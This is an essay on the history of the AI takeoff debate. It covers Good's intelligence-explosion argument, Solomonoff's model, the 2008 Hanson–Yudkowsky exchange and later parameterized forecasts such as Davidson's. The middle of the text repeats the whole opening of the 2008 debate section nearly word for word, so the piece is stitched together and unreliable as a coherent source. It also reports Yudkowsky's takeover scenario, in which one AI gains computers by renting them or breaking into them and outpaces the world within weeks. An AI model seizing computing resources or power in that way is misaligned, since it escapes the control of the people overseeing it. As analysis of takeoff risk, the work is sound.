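# From Verbal Argument to Parameterized Models in the AI Takeoff Debate, 2008 to 2026

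## The takeoff question and the equations behind it

In AI discussions, takeoff is the period when AI systems approach and then pass human ability. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to get from one stated level of ability to another. Guesses have ranged from hours to decades.

In the best-known early exchange on AI takeoff, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject on the blog Overcoming Bias in the second half of 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. ("Foom" is a comic-book sound effect for something going up very suddenly.) They argued mostly in words, but since 2023 much of the debate has moved to mathematical models whose results depend on a few named quantities.

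People care about takeoff speed because it affects how much time there is to react. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that AI abilities could outpace both safety research and society's capacity to respond, and that a developer a few months ahead of its rivals could gain an unbeatable lead. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* add that a fast takeoff leaves fewer warning shots, meaning early, survivable accidents that might persuade governments and companies to cooperate.

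### Good's argument

The reasoning behind a fast takeoff is much older than the 2008 debate. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

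Good's version of the argument is very compressed, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) unpacked it in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than they are. It is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a more intelligent machine than the best one people could design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. Chalmers noted that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared across systems. It also assumes that nothing interrupts the sequence, such as a war or a decision by the designers, human or artificial, to stop.

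Even granting all that, the argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. On some scale, the second machine might score 10 points above the first, the third 5 points above the second, the fourth 2.5 above the third, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, as Good said, but none would score more than 20 points above the first. Each step could also be large but take thirty years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, noted that many people had since questioned Good's "unquestionably", and described the open problem as the quantitative question of whether using improvements in thinking to make further improvements keeps producing worthwhile gains.

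The process Good described is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include both an AI that rewrites its own files and one that helps build a separate successor, even if people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. "Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term for AI progress that speeds up because AI systems help build better AI systems. So one can accept that recursive self-improvement is already under way, in the modest sense that AI writes some of the code for new AI, without expecting an explosion.

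### What "fast" has meant

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff in which a single AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reproduces Hanson's 2011 summary of the claim he was rejecting, that one team's AI could go "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". This claim specifies a starting point (tiny), an end point (world domination) and who gets there (one team's AI).

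Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the topic to a wide readership, measured takeoff from a later starting point, human-level AI, to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the book, he called this transition slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) changed both the start and end points of the interval. Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the switch within a year if they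 prioritised it. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He chose this interval because he thought the important disagreement was more about the approach to human-level AI than about what comes after.

These choices matter a lot because they can give different takeoff speeds for the same events. Suppose AI takes three years to go from 20% of tasks to 100%, then nine more months to reach superintelligence, which is close to Davidson's best guess. Takeoff lasts three years by Davidson's measure but nine months by Bostrom's, which he counts as moderate. It is slow by the standard Yudkowsky set in 2008.

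Another measure has become common since then, the number of years of AI progress at the earlier pace that would fit into one calendar year. Davidson and Tom Houlden use it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forecast from 2025. "Ten years in one", for example, is still a time between two levels of ability, because the upper level is the one the old trend would have reached after ten years.

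Davidson's slides separate capabilities takeoff speed (how quickly AI improves) from impact takeoff speed (how quickly its effects grow). One could instead time takeoff by the economy, for instance as the years it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 30%. This is easy to measure, but slow adoption and other bottlenecks could hold output back while AI improved explosively, so anyone watching only the growth figures would notice late.

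### One equation for the feedback

Good's argument describes a loop: better AI makes for faster improvement of AI. The simplest way to turn that into mathematics is an equation with two adjustable numbers,

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A is the level of AI ability (or, in many of the models, the quality of AI software), and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p fixes how strongly present ability feeds back into improvement: when A doubles, the yearly gain goes up by a factor of 2 to the power p. Ord writes this exponent as r, but much of the literature uses r for a different quantity, so p is safer. Several recent models arrive at the same form by way of an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

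Later growth depends on whether p is below, equal to or above 1. Each case in the table starts at A = 1 with k = 0.25, so all three initially grow at a rate of 25% a year.

| Years elapsed | A when p = 0.5 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 40 |
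| 4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | no finite value |
| 8 | 4.0 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With p at 0.5, AI improves by more each year, but the yearly gain grows more slowly than A, so relative growth falls from 25% a year at the start to 12.5% by year 8. The first doubling takes 3.3 years, the second 4.7 and the third 6.6.

When p is exactly 1, the gain is proportional to A. This is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest, and every doubling takes about 2.8 years.

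With p at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the curve rises toward a vertical line at year 4 without ever reaching it. Mathematicians call the line a vertical asymptote and the moment a singularity. Any p above 1 eventually produces a singularity.

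That can take a long time, though. With the same k, four years of growth multiply A by 2.6 if p is 0.9 and by 2.9 if p is 1.1. Anyone measuring AI progress over those four years would struggle to tell the two curves apart, even though the curve with p = 1.1 reaches a vertical asymptote 36 years later and the other never does. A p above 1 therefore means that growth accelerates, but the speed of takeoff also depends on k and on how far p is above 1.

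Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes A would actually become infinite; they expect the equation to stop describing reality at some point before the asymptote. Plenty of growth that looks exponential at first turns out to be the lower half of an S-shaped curve, and an accelerating curve could flatten in the same way. The important question is how far A rises before that happens. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point, the equation could be badly wrong about the last few weeks and still be right about almost all of the rise. Chalmers argues similarly that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and infinite intelligence, but that human brains are probably nowhere near the limits those laws set. Ord separately objects that the equation ignores the time each trip round the loop takes.

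### Solomonoff's doublings

The p = 2 column has a history. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers work to make it double, and suppose that AI systems running on those same computers take over the research. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast. Two years' worth of their work now takes one year on the calendar. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and

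2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

The exponent is 2 because faster computers speed up progress in two ways. Progress is proportional to the speed already reached, as it would be with p at 1, and the researchers themselves also run faster. The timing of the limit is sensitive to small details. In this version, the researchers speed up only when a doubling is complete, and the limit comes after 4 years. If they sped up continuously, it would come after about 2.9 years.

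Both Ord and Chalmers trace the idea to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, but the tidy sequence is a later simplification (Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996). Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) used different numbers and a somewhat different mechanism, in which the number of researchers grows, whereas in the retelling they get faster. In his model, the cost of computing halves every four years while the community of computer scientists stays at its human size. A fixed yearly budget buys artificial computer scientists. As they enlarge the community, costs fall proportionally faster, so the same budget buys still more of them. Once the artificial community matches the human one, costs halve every two years.

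Solomonoff combined these assumptions into one equation for the size of the community. When the community is large, its growth rises with the square of its size, so this is the p = 2 case again. If a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, as much computing capacity as the whole human community has, the community's size becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51.

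Solomonoff estimated that hardware to match one human brain cost perhaps ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would stand in for the world's computer scientists. Forty years of falling costs would bring the price of all ten thousand down from 100 billion dollars to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 more years, or around 2036. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He settled on a hundredfold growth in the scientific community over those 11 years.

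Equations for takeoff existed more than twenty years before Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange, and Solomonoff's already have the main weakness of such models. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to reach infinity less than five times as long, and no budget above zero prevents it. The explosion comes from the form of the equation, which assumes that a community twice as large always cuts costs twice as fast. If each hardware improvement is harder to find than the last, that assumption fails, and a more accurate budget won't fix the model.

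### Parameters, simulations and cruxes

The budget in Solomonoff's model is a parameter, a number that someone has to estimate or assume and that helps determine the result. In the basic equation, k and p are parameters. Modern takeoff models have more parameters, and nobody has precise values for most of them.

A Monte Carlo simulation is a way to cope with that. The modeller gives each parameter a range of values, some more likely than others, instead of a single value. A computer then runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing a random value for each parameter from its range. Among Davidson's runs that reached full automation by 2100, half took less than 2.9 years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%, a tenth took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5 years.

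Such a spread captures uncertainty about the parameters but assumes the model itself is right. Davidson knew the model left out factors such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in deploying new systems, so he adjusted the results by eye. The adjustment left his median almost unchanged at 3 years, but widened the middle 80% of his probability to between 0.3 and 20 years.

A crux is a question whose answer would change the view of at least one side in a dispute. The equation's parameters don't always match the cruxes. If two people accept the basic equation but one thinks p is 0.7 and the other thinks it is 1.5, then p is a crux for them, and they can look for evidence about it. If one of them denies that any single number A can represent the ability of AI systems, even a perfect measurement of p would not change that person's view. Other cruxes are missing from the equation. It has no term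 for whether one project would pull ahead of the rest of the world, which was half of what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's 2025 forecast granted that its function and parameters were simple, but objected that estimating the parameter values was not simple at all, and that the forecast did far too little to stress how crude the estimates were. On this view, a person's hunch about takeoff can go into a model as a guess about a parameter and come out looking like a result. A more hopeful view is that breaking a hunch into parameters at least lets other people check it piece by piece. It remains an open question whether putting numbers on the 2008 dispute settled it or only restated it in new terms.

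## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The debate opened on 12 November 2008, when Hanson posted on Overcoming Bias about an imaginary company called UberTool. It would pick a set of tools useful for improving one another, spend millions improving them in private, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects about fifty posts, most of which Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote over the following month.

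Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, had already tried something like UberTool. In 1962 he proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand people. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that the tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. He thought good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so he doubted that a small team of AI minds would do better.

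Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. In the comments under his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compared Engelbart's inventions to bonds that pay a low rate of interest. The inventions made the team's engineering a little faster, but not enough to produce many more inventions. Better software also did not change the brains of the people using it. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve its own thinking would be different, and most of his case depends on how large that difference would be.

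### Why Yudkowsky expected a stall or an explosion

His post "Recursive Self-Improvement" divides progress into layers. Natural selection designed human brains. People used their brains to develop methods such as science, used those methods to produce knowledge such as the theory of gravity, and used that knowledge to build bridges. But they could never redesign the brain itself. An AI might work on the practical problem of finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories while its own memory runs on the old one. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm and bring an improved mind to the next problem.

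Yudkowsky then considered how fast progress had been without this loop. Under roughly constant selection pressure, brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate (his main evidence was how little chimpanzee brains differ from ours). Human brains, which have hardly changed in ten thousand years, produced technology that grew exponentially or faster. He argued that if the end of such a chain feeds back into its beginning, ordinary exponential growth is unlikely. Either each improvement yields too little to reach the next one and the process stalls, or the improvements cascade.

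Yudkowsky had examples of self-improvement that stalled. A compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, can optimise itself, but it gets faster only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. His example of a cascade came from physics. The later essay *Why AI may not foom* notes how often he returned to the nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to 1.0006 new ones, 1,000 neutrons become about 400,000 after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 0.9994, only two or three are left.

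AI would improve smoothly at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate. Yudkowsky called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought AI was unlikely to pass through it. In his next post, "Hard Takeoff", he added that an AI improving too slowly to matter might suddenly get many more computers, by renting them or breaking into them. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, that could set off a cascade of improvements. Because of jumps like this, he didn't believe any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively.

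One commenter, Phil Goetz, asked how Yudkowsky could call the keyhole unlikely if the calculations couldn't be done, since the honest conclusion would then seem to be "I don't know what will happen".

I think the objection is a good one, and the basic equation from the previous section, dA/dt = k × A^p, makes it more precise. With k at 0.25 again, A takes 72 years to rise a hundredfold if p is 0.5, 18 years if p is 1, and 4 years if p is 2. These are all human timescales, so the keyhole is quite wide in this equation, but a much larger k would close it. Yudkowsky believed that physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster than ours. If k were a million times larger, even the 72-year case would take only 38 minutes.

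## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The debate opened on 12 November 2008, when Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias to imagine a company called UberTool. It would pick a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, spend millions improving them in private, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Over the following month, he and Yudkowsky wrote most of the about fifty posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

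Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, had already tried something like UberTool. In 1962 he proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand people. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that the tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. He thought good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so he saw little reason to expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

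Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. In the comments under his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compared Engelbart's inventions to bonds that pay low interest. They sped up the team's engineering a little, but not enough to produce many more inventions. Better software also didn't change its users' brains. An AI that could improve its own thinking would be different, and most of Yudkowsky's case depends on the size of that difference.

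### Why Yudkowsky expected a stall or an explosion

His post "Recursive Self-Improvement" divides progress into layers. Natural selection designed human brains, brains worked out methods such as science, those methods produced knowledge such as the theory of gravity, and people used that knowledge to build bridges. But the people building bridges could never redesign the brain. An AI could work on a practical problem that also affects its own mind, such as finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If it finds one, it can replace the algorithm its own memory uses and bring an improved mind to the next problem.

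Yudkowsky then looked at how progress had gone without this loop. Under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate (his main evidence was the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains). Human brains, which have hardly changed in ten thousand years, produced technology that grew exponentially or faster. He argued that if the output of such a process improves the intelligence that produces it, ordinary exponential growth is unlikely. Either each improvement yields too little to reach the next one and the process stalls, or the improvements cascade.

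Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that stalls. A compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, can optimise itself, but it gets faster only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. His example of a cascade was the nuclear chain reaction, and the later essay *Why AI may not foom* notes how often he returned to it. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to 1.0006 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons become about 400,000 after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 0.9994, only two or three are left.

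Yudkowsky argued that AI would improve smoothly at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate. He called this condition the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought AI was unlikely to meet it. His next post, "Hard Takeoff", added that an AI improving too slowly to matter might suddenly get many more computers, by renting them or breaking into them. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, that could be enough to start a rapid series of further improvements. Because of jumps like this, he didn't believe any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively.

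One commenter, Phil Goetz, asked how Yudkowsky could call the keyhole unlikely if nobody can do the calculations, since the natural conclusion would be that nobody knows what will happen.

The basic equation, dA/dt = k × A^p, sharpens this objection. If k is 0.25, A takes 72 years to rise a hundredfold when p is 0.5, 18 years when p is 1, and 4 years when p is 2. These are all human timescales, so the keyhole is quite wide in this equation, but it closes if k is much larger. Yudkowsky believed that physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster than ours, and multiplying k by a million shortens even the 72-year case to 38 minutes.

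Yudkowsky also made a separate argument about timescales. A processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He argued that nothing about computers favours the range between those two numbers, so an intelligence explosion, if one happens, will probably take either fewer operations or more. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. How narrow the range looks depends on the comparison. He compared it with the scale from the shortest physical time to the age of the universe, of which four orders of magnitude are a small part. If plausible values span only ten orders of magnitude, the range covers 40% of that span.

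Yudkowsky also named outcomes his analysis ruled out. One was an AI that its programmers improve smoothly to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, with no intelligence explosion. Another was a large population of specialised AIs that could do everything humans do only by working together. Because both men committed to claims like these, a later essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, could try to score their predictions from the book alone.

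### Hanson on loops and diminishing returns

Hanson argued that feedback loops are common but rarely cause explosive growth. For example, a larger population produces more inventors, whose inventions can support a larger population. Cheaper transport allows a more specialised economy, which can develop better transport. In "Wrapping Up", his summary of 7 December, he wrote that dozens of such factors usually grow together and speed one another up, "yet usually it all adds up to exponential growth, with rare jumps". A model that includes only two of these factors and omits diminishing returns can accelerate to infinity. In his view, a real explosion would require a loop much stronger than everything working against it.

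A feedback loop isn't enough to cause an explosion. Suppose X grows at a rate of Y^a and Y grows at a rate of X^b. They explode only if a times b is greater than 1. If a is 1.2 and b is 0.8, the product is 0.96, so there is no explosion, even though doubling Y more than doubles X's growth rate.

The same example raises a problem for Hanson. Steady exponential growth requires a times b to equal exactly 1, which looks like as much of a coincidence as Yudkowsky's keyhole. Hanson could answer that economies have grown roughly exponentially for long periods, whatever the reason. As a partial explanation, Yudkowsky himself suggested that people move investment to wherever it pays best, which evens out returns and can make growth look exponential over short periods.

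Hanson also objected to judging how likely an outcome is by counting the models that produce it. Dot-com companies were notorious for "hockey-stick" forecasts, in which sales grow slowly and then rise sharply. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand, finds that nearly all show either very slow or very fast growth, and asks for money because even a 0.1% chance of very fast growth would make the investment worthwhile. The flaw is that very few million-dollar investments return billions, however many models predict such returns. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's choice between stalling and exploding had the same flaw.

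Yudkowsky replied that hockey-stick growth does sometimes happen, citing Microsoft and Google. He blamed much of the slowing in human economies on bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, none of which should affect a single mind. Hanson thought the main cause was that people make the easy improvements first, so the ones that remain are harder. An AI working on its own design would face that problem too, even if it avoided the obstacles Yudkowsky listed.

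### The equations on each side

Although Yudkowsky distrusted quantitative forecasts, he wrote down a model, which he called Moore's Researchers. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky treated it as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. In suitable units, speed s after t years is

s = e^t

But researchers have always thought at the same speed, so the record fits another reading equally well: chips improve with the amount of thinking that researchers do. Let y be the time that passes from the researchers' point of view. Then s = e^y. Now suppose that the researchers are uploads, software copies of human brains, and that they run on the newest chips. When the chips double in speed, the researchers live through twice as much time per calendar year:

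dy/dt = s = e^y

The solution, y = −ln(C − t) for a constant C, goes to infinity when t reaches C. In terms of speed s, the equation is ds/dt = s^2, the p = 2 case that Solomonoff had reached in 1985. If the first doubling takes 18 months, infinitely many doublings fit into three years.

Yudkowsky used the model to work out what would happen if chip progress stopped for ten years from 2020. Uploads that started at human speed in 2008 would be running 256 times faster than people by the time they had lived through the twelve years to 2020. They would experience the pause as ten years, but it would last two weeks on an ordinary calendar.

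For this to work, Yudkowsky had to assume that the chip factories' robots, the customers and the investors would all keep pace with the researchers. He called the scenario unrealistic and, by his standards, not very interesting, since the researchers get faster but no smarter. He wanted it to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, the next doubling might have taken 17 months instead of 18. Uploads given chips from six doublings ahead, however, would make progress 64 times faster. One commenter disputed the Intel example, arguing that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Hanson noted that a chip expert, Jed Harris, also seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky about this.

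Hanson found the model extremely stark because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also asked what Yudkowsky meant by "recursion". If the word means accelerating growth, he argued, one still has to show that a given scenario is recursive, and if it means a loop of things that help each other grow, one still has to show that the loop accelerates. Yudkowsky replied that he meant replacing a curve y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), not either of Hanson's definitions.

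Much of the predicted acceleration comes from that substitution. It turns a straight line into an exponential, and an exponential into a curve that becomes infinite in finite time. Even a curve that flattens, such as y = √t, can become one that steepens, since the equation dy/dt = √y has the solution y = t^2/4. (Yudkowsky said in the comments that with sublinear returns the recursive version would be slower than the original, which is wrong for this example after the first few units of time.) The substitution makes sense for uploads, because faster chips would give them more thinking time. For an AI rewriting its own code, it assumes that what the AI has achieved so far sets its rate of progress, which was the point in dispute.

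Hanson based his growth models on history. His 1998 paper, "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes", described the past as a series of long periods of exponential growth, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. He counted three sudden jumps in the growth rate, so he expected another jump rather than continuous acceleration. This prediction assumes that the pattern will continue. The past jumps give a rough size for the next one, but they don't show that AI must cause it.

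His other 1998 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", examined what happens when computers can do workers' jobs. Hanson said that it used learning by doing, one of the simplest ways to explain technological progress in a growth model. In such models, each doubling of accumulated practice typically raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Cheap machine workers increase production, which adds practice and so improves technology. Yudkowsky read the paper and objected that it never mentioned minds faster than human ones. He thought the workers in Hanson's future were the same as human workers, except cheaper and more numerous.

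Hanson answered that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers, their hours and their speed of thought. Yudkowsky replied that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Hanson then agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed differently from their number. This was one of the few places where they made progress, and it came while they were arguing about a specific term in a model. Modern takeoff models have a parameter for how much output is lost when more researchers work at once.

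### Twenty insights

Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky might disagree mainly about what makes a mind effective. He divided any system into its architecture (its most important and least modular features) and its content (the many small parts that can be added or replaced separately). If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, many developers can contribute and progress should be broad. A sudden leap by one project, which they also debated, would need big improvements in architecture.

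Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which would make an AI twice as effective and give it just enough extra ability to find the next. Twenty doublings would multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. Hanson thought this was "nowhere near enough" to take over the world.

A few days later, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson estimated how much an AI's ability would have to grow for it to overpower the world. He measured ability by something like economic output. The world has nearly 10^10 people, so the AI would need about ten orders of magnitude more ability than one person, and it would start out far below one person. He put the total growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings" (twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings).

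Yudkowsky rejected this total. He expected programmers to spend some number of years bringing an AI to a critical point. From there, it would need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to develop molecular nanotechnology, which he thought would let it build almost anything, and further growth would follow. Hanson's twenty insights, which gave a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude, would therefore have been enough even at the top of Yudkowsky's range. They disagreed about how much improvement was needed as well as how many insights there were to find.

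Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could count the insights, so they argued from how minds and machines seemed to work. Yudkowsky said that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight. His prime example was the Bayes net, which represents what causes what and with what probability. He thought evolution had put the human brain together haphazardly, and he saw flaws throughout it. Scientists spend much of their time chasing false leads and clinging to bad ideas, and he guessed that fixing this alone would speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold.

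Hanson couldn't see how that followed. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Visible flaws suggest that better designs exist, but finding them could still be slow. In AI research, he saw endless variations on a few old architectural ideas, in systems that were short of content. He had more sympathy for Cyc, a long-running project to teach a computer common sense by entering huge numbers of facts, but Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

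In a 2010 post that the book includes, Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that nobody expects a brilliant theory of city design to produce a city that suddenly outperforms all others, because a city's success depends mostly on getting many details right. The comparison supports his position only if the same is true of minds, which Hanson had reasons to believe but had not measured.

### How fast each side thought it would be

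By December 2008 both had given figures, though for different things.

| Who | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Time for one AI to become far smarter than anything else | Hours to weeks |
| Yudkowsky | A slower takeoff that would still carry his argument | 2 years |
| Hanson | Transition to a new rate of world growth | Several years |
| Hanson | World growth rate after the transition | 100 to 1,000 times faster |
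| Hanson | Doubling time of the new economy | A week to a month |

The two-year figure comes from "What I Think, If Not Why", where Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented.

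Hanson also expected very fast growth. The later essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting "a gradual affair", like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That fits how he thought inventions would build on one another, but an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson read Yudkowsky as claiming sixty doublings in one week, or one every 2.8 hours. At Hanson's own rates, sixty doublings would take between 14 months and five years, if growth continued that long. The lower end is shorter than the two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky was willing to accept. The comparison is loose because it sets the whole world's output against the abilities of one AI, but it suggests that calendar speed was a smaller part of the disagreement than the word "foom" implies. Hanson himself said that the main disagreement was over whether a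 single project would pull ahead.

### The quarrel over abstractions

The debate stopped because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counts as a good reason. Hanson's rule was to test ideas near and apply them far. He argued that new concepts and mechanisms are easy to invent, so people should first try them on subjects they know a lot about. For the distant future, they should rely on concepts that have already proved useful. Economists had spent decades comparing growth models with data and with one another, but Yudkowsky's ideas about recursion and optimisation had not been tested in a comparable way, and Hanson called them unvetted.

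In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky replied that many concepts can fit the same past but give different predictions about the future. Moore's law is consistent with chips improving with time, with investment, or with the amount of thinking researchers do. The choice hardly mattered while all three rose together, but it would matter enormously if the researchers were software running on those chips.

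He found the same problem in a growth theory that commenters had recommended to him. In this theory, new ideas come from combining old ones. If they are combined three at a time, for example, 100 ideas allow 161,700 combinations. But the rest of the theory relied only on the conclusion that there are more possible ideas than people to explore them, so data that fit this conclusion are weak evidence that ideas come from combinations.

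Yudkowsky asked what would have happened to Moore's law if, in 1970, computers had been able to run human-level researchers at normal speed, and which vetted abstraction could answer that. Hanson offered his machine-intelligence paper, and Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take before it too became unvetted. He suspected that Hanson disliked his conclusions for other reasons and was holding the Moore's Researchers scenario to a stricter standard. Hanson said that most readers couldn't judge which model was better vetted, but that specialists in growth could. They discussed asking an economist to referee, but Yudkowsky doubted that experts whose whole experience was with humans would know which of their assumptions might fail for other minds.

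Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in one exchange. He asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them reasonably well. Someone following his rule could therefore miss a change as large as the one he and Yudkowsky were debating. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky's concepts were right, and he had no comparable way for outsiders to check them.

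They also disagreed about which events AI resembled. Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry, when growth jumped but many people shared in it. Yudkowsky thought farming was too modest a comparison, and compared AI to the first molecule that copied itself and the first human minds. Hanson asked why anyone should accept those comparisons, and pointed out that most AI researchers and growth economists expected nothing like Yudkowsky's growth rates. With so few examples of either kind, the forecast depends almost entirely on which comparison is chosen. On 7 December Hanson wrote that the discussion had taken more time than he had available. The next day Yudkowsky said he was feeling burned by it too.

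### The 2011 debate and the book

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion, which was narrower than the blog exchange, was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. In a summary he posted afterwards, Hanson said the key issue was how big and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. The same question was behind his twenty-insights calculation, and it was now central to his case.

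The book's 2013 edition added a long summary and analysis by the writer Kaj Sotala, which gave newcomers a single account of an argument scattered across posts, comments and a live event. A short reaction at the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and without one dominant owner. Its author was surprised, though, that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, and argued that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

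## First attempts to formalize the dispute, 2010 to 2017

By 2010, many equations for runaway growth already existed. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed more than a dozen models, covering world population, cities, computing and whole economies. He found that even slightly increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, can produce radical growth. Some economists had chosen their equations to prevent this, and Sandberg quoted two who required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time. He thought this requirement was too strict, because a model that breaks down later can still describe the near future well.

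Small changes to a formula could also decide the outcome. In one model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, knowledge X grows at a rate of X × (1 + log X), so it increases extremely fast but stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm makes X infinite in finite time. Historical records would probably never be precise enough to tell these two curves apart.

Sandberg found no model of an intelligence explosion itself. The existing models included more researchers, faster computers or cheaper labour, but not minds that design smarter minds. He thought building such a model might be the hardest problem in the field, since it seemed to require either a general understanding of superhuman minds or some way to put limits on their abilities.

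### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

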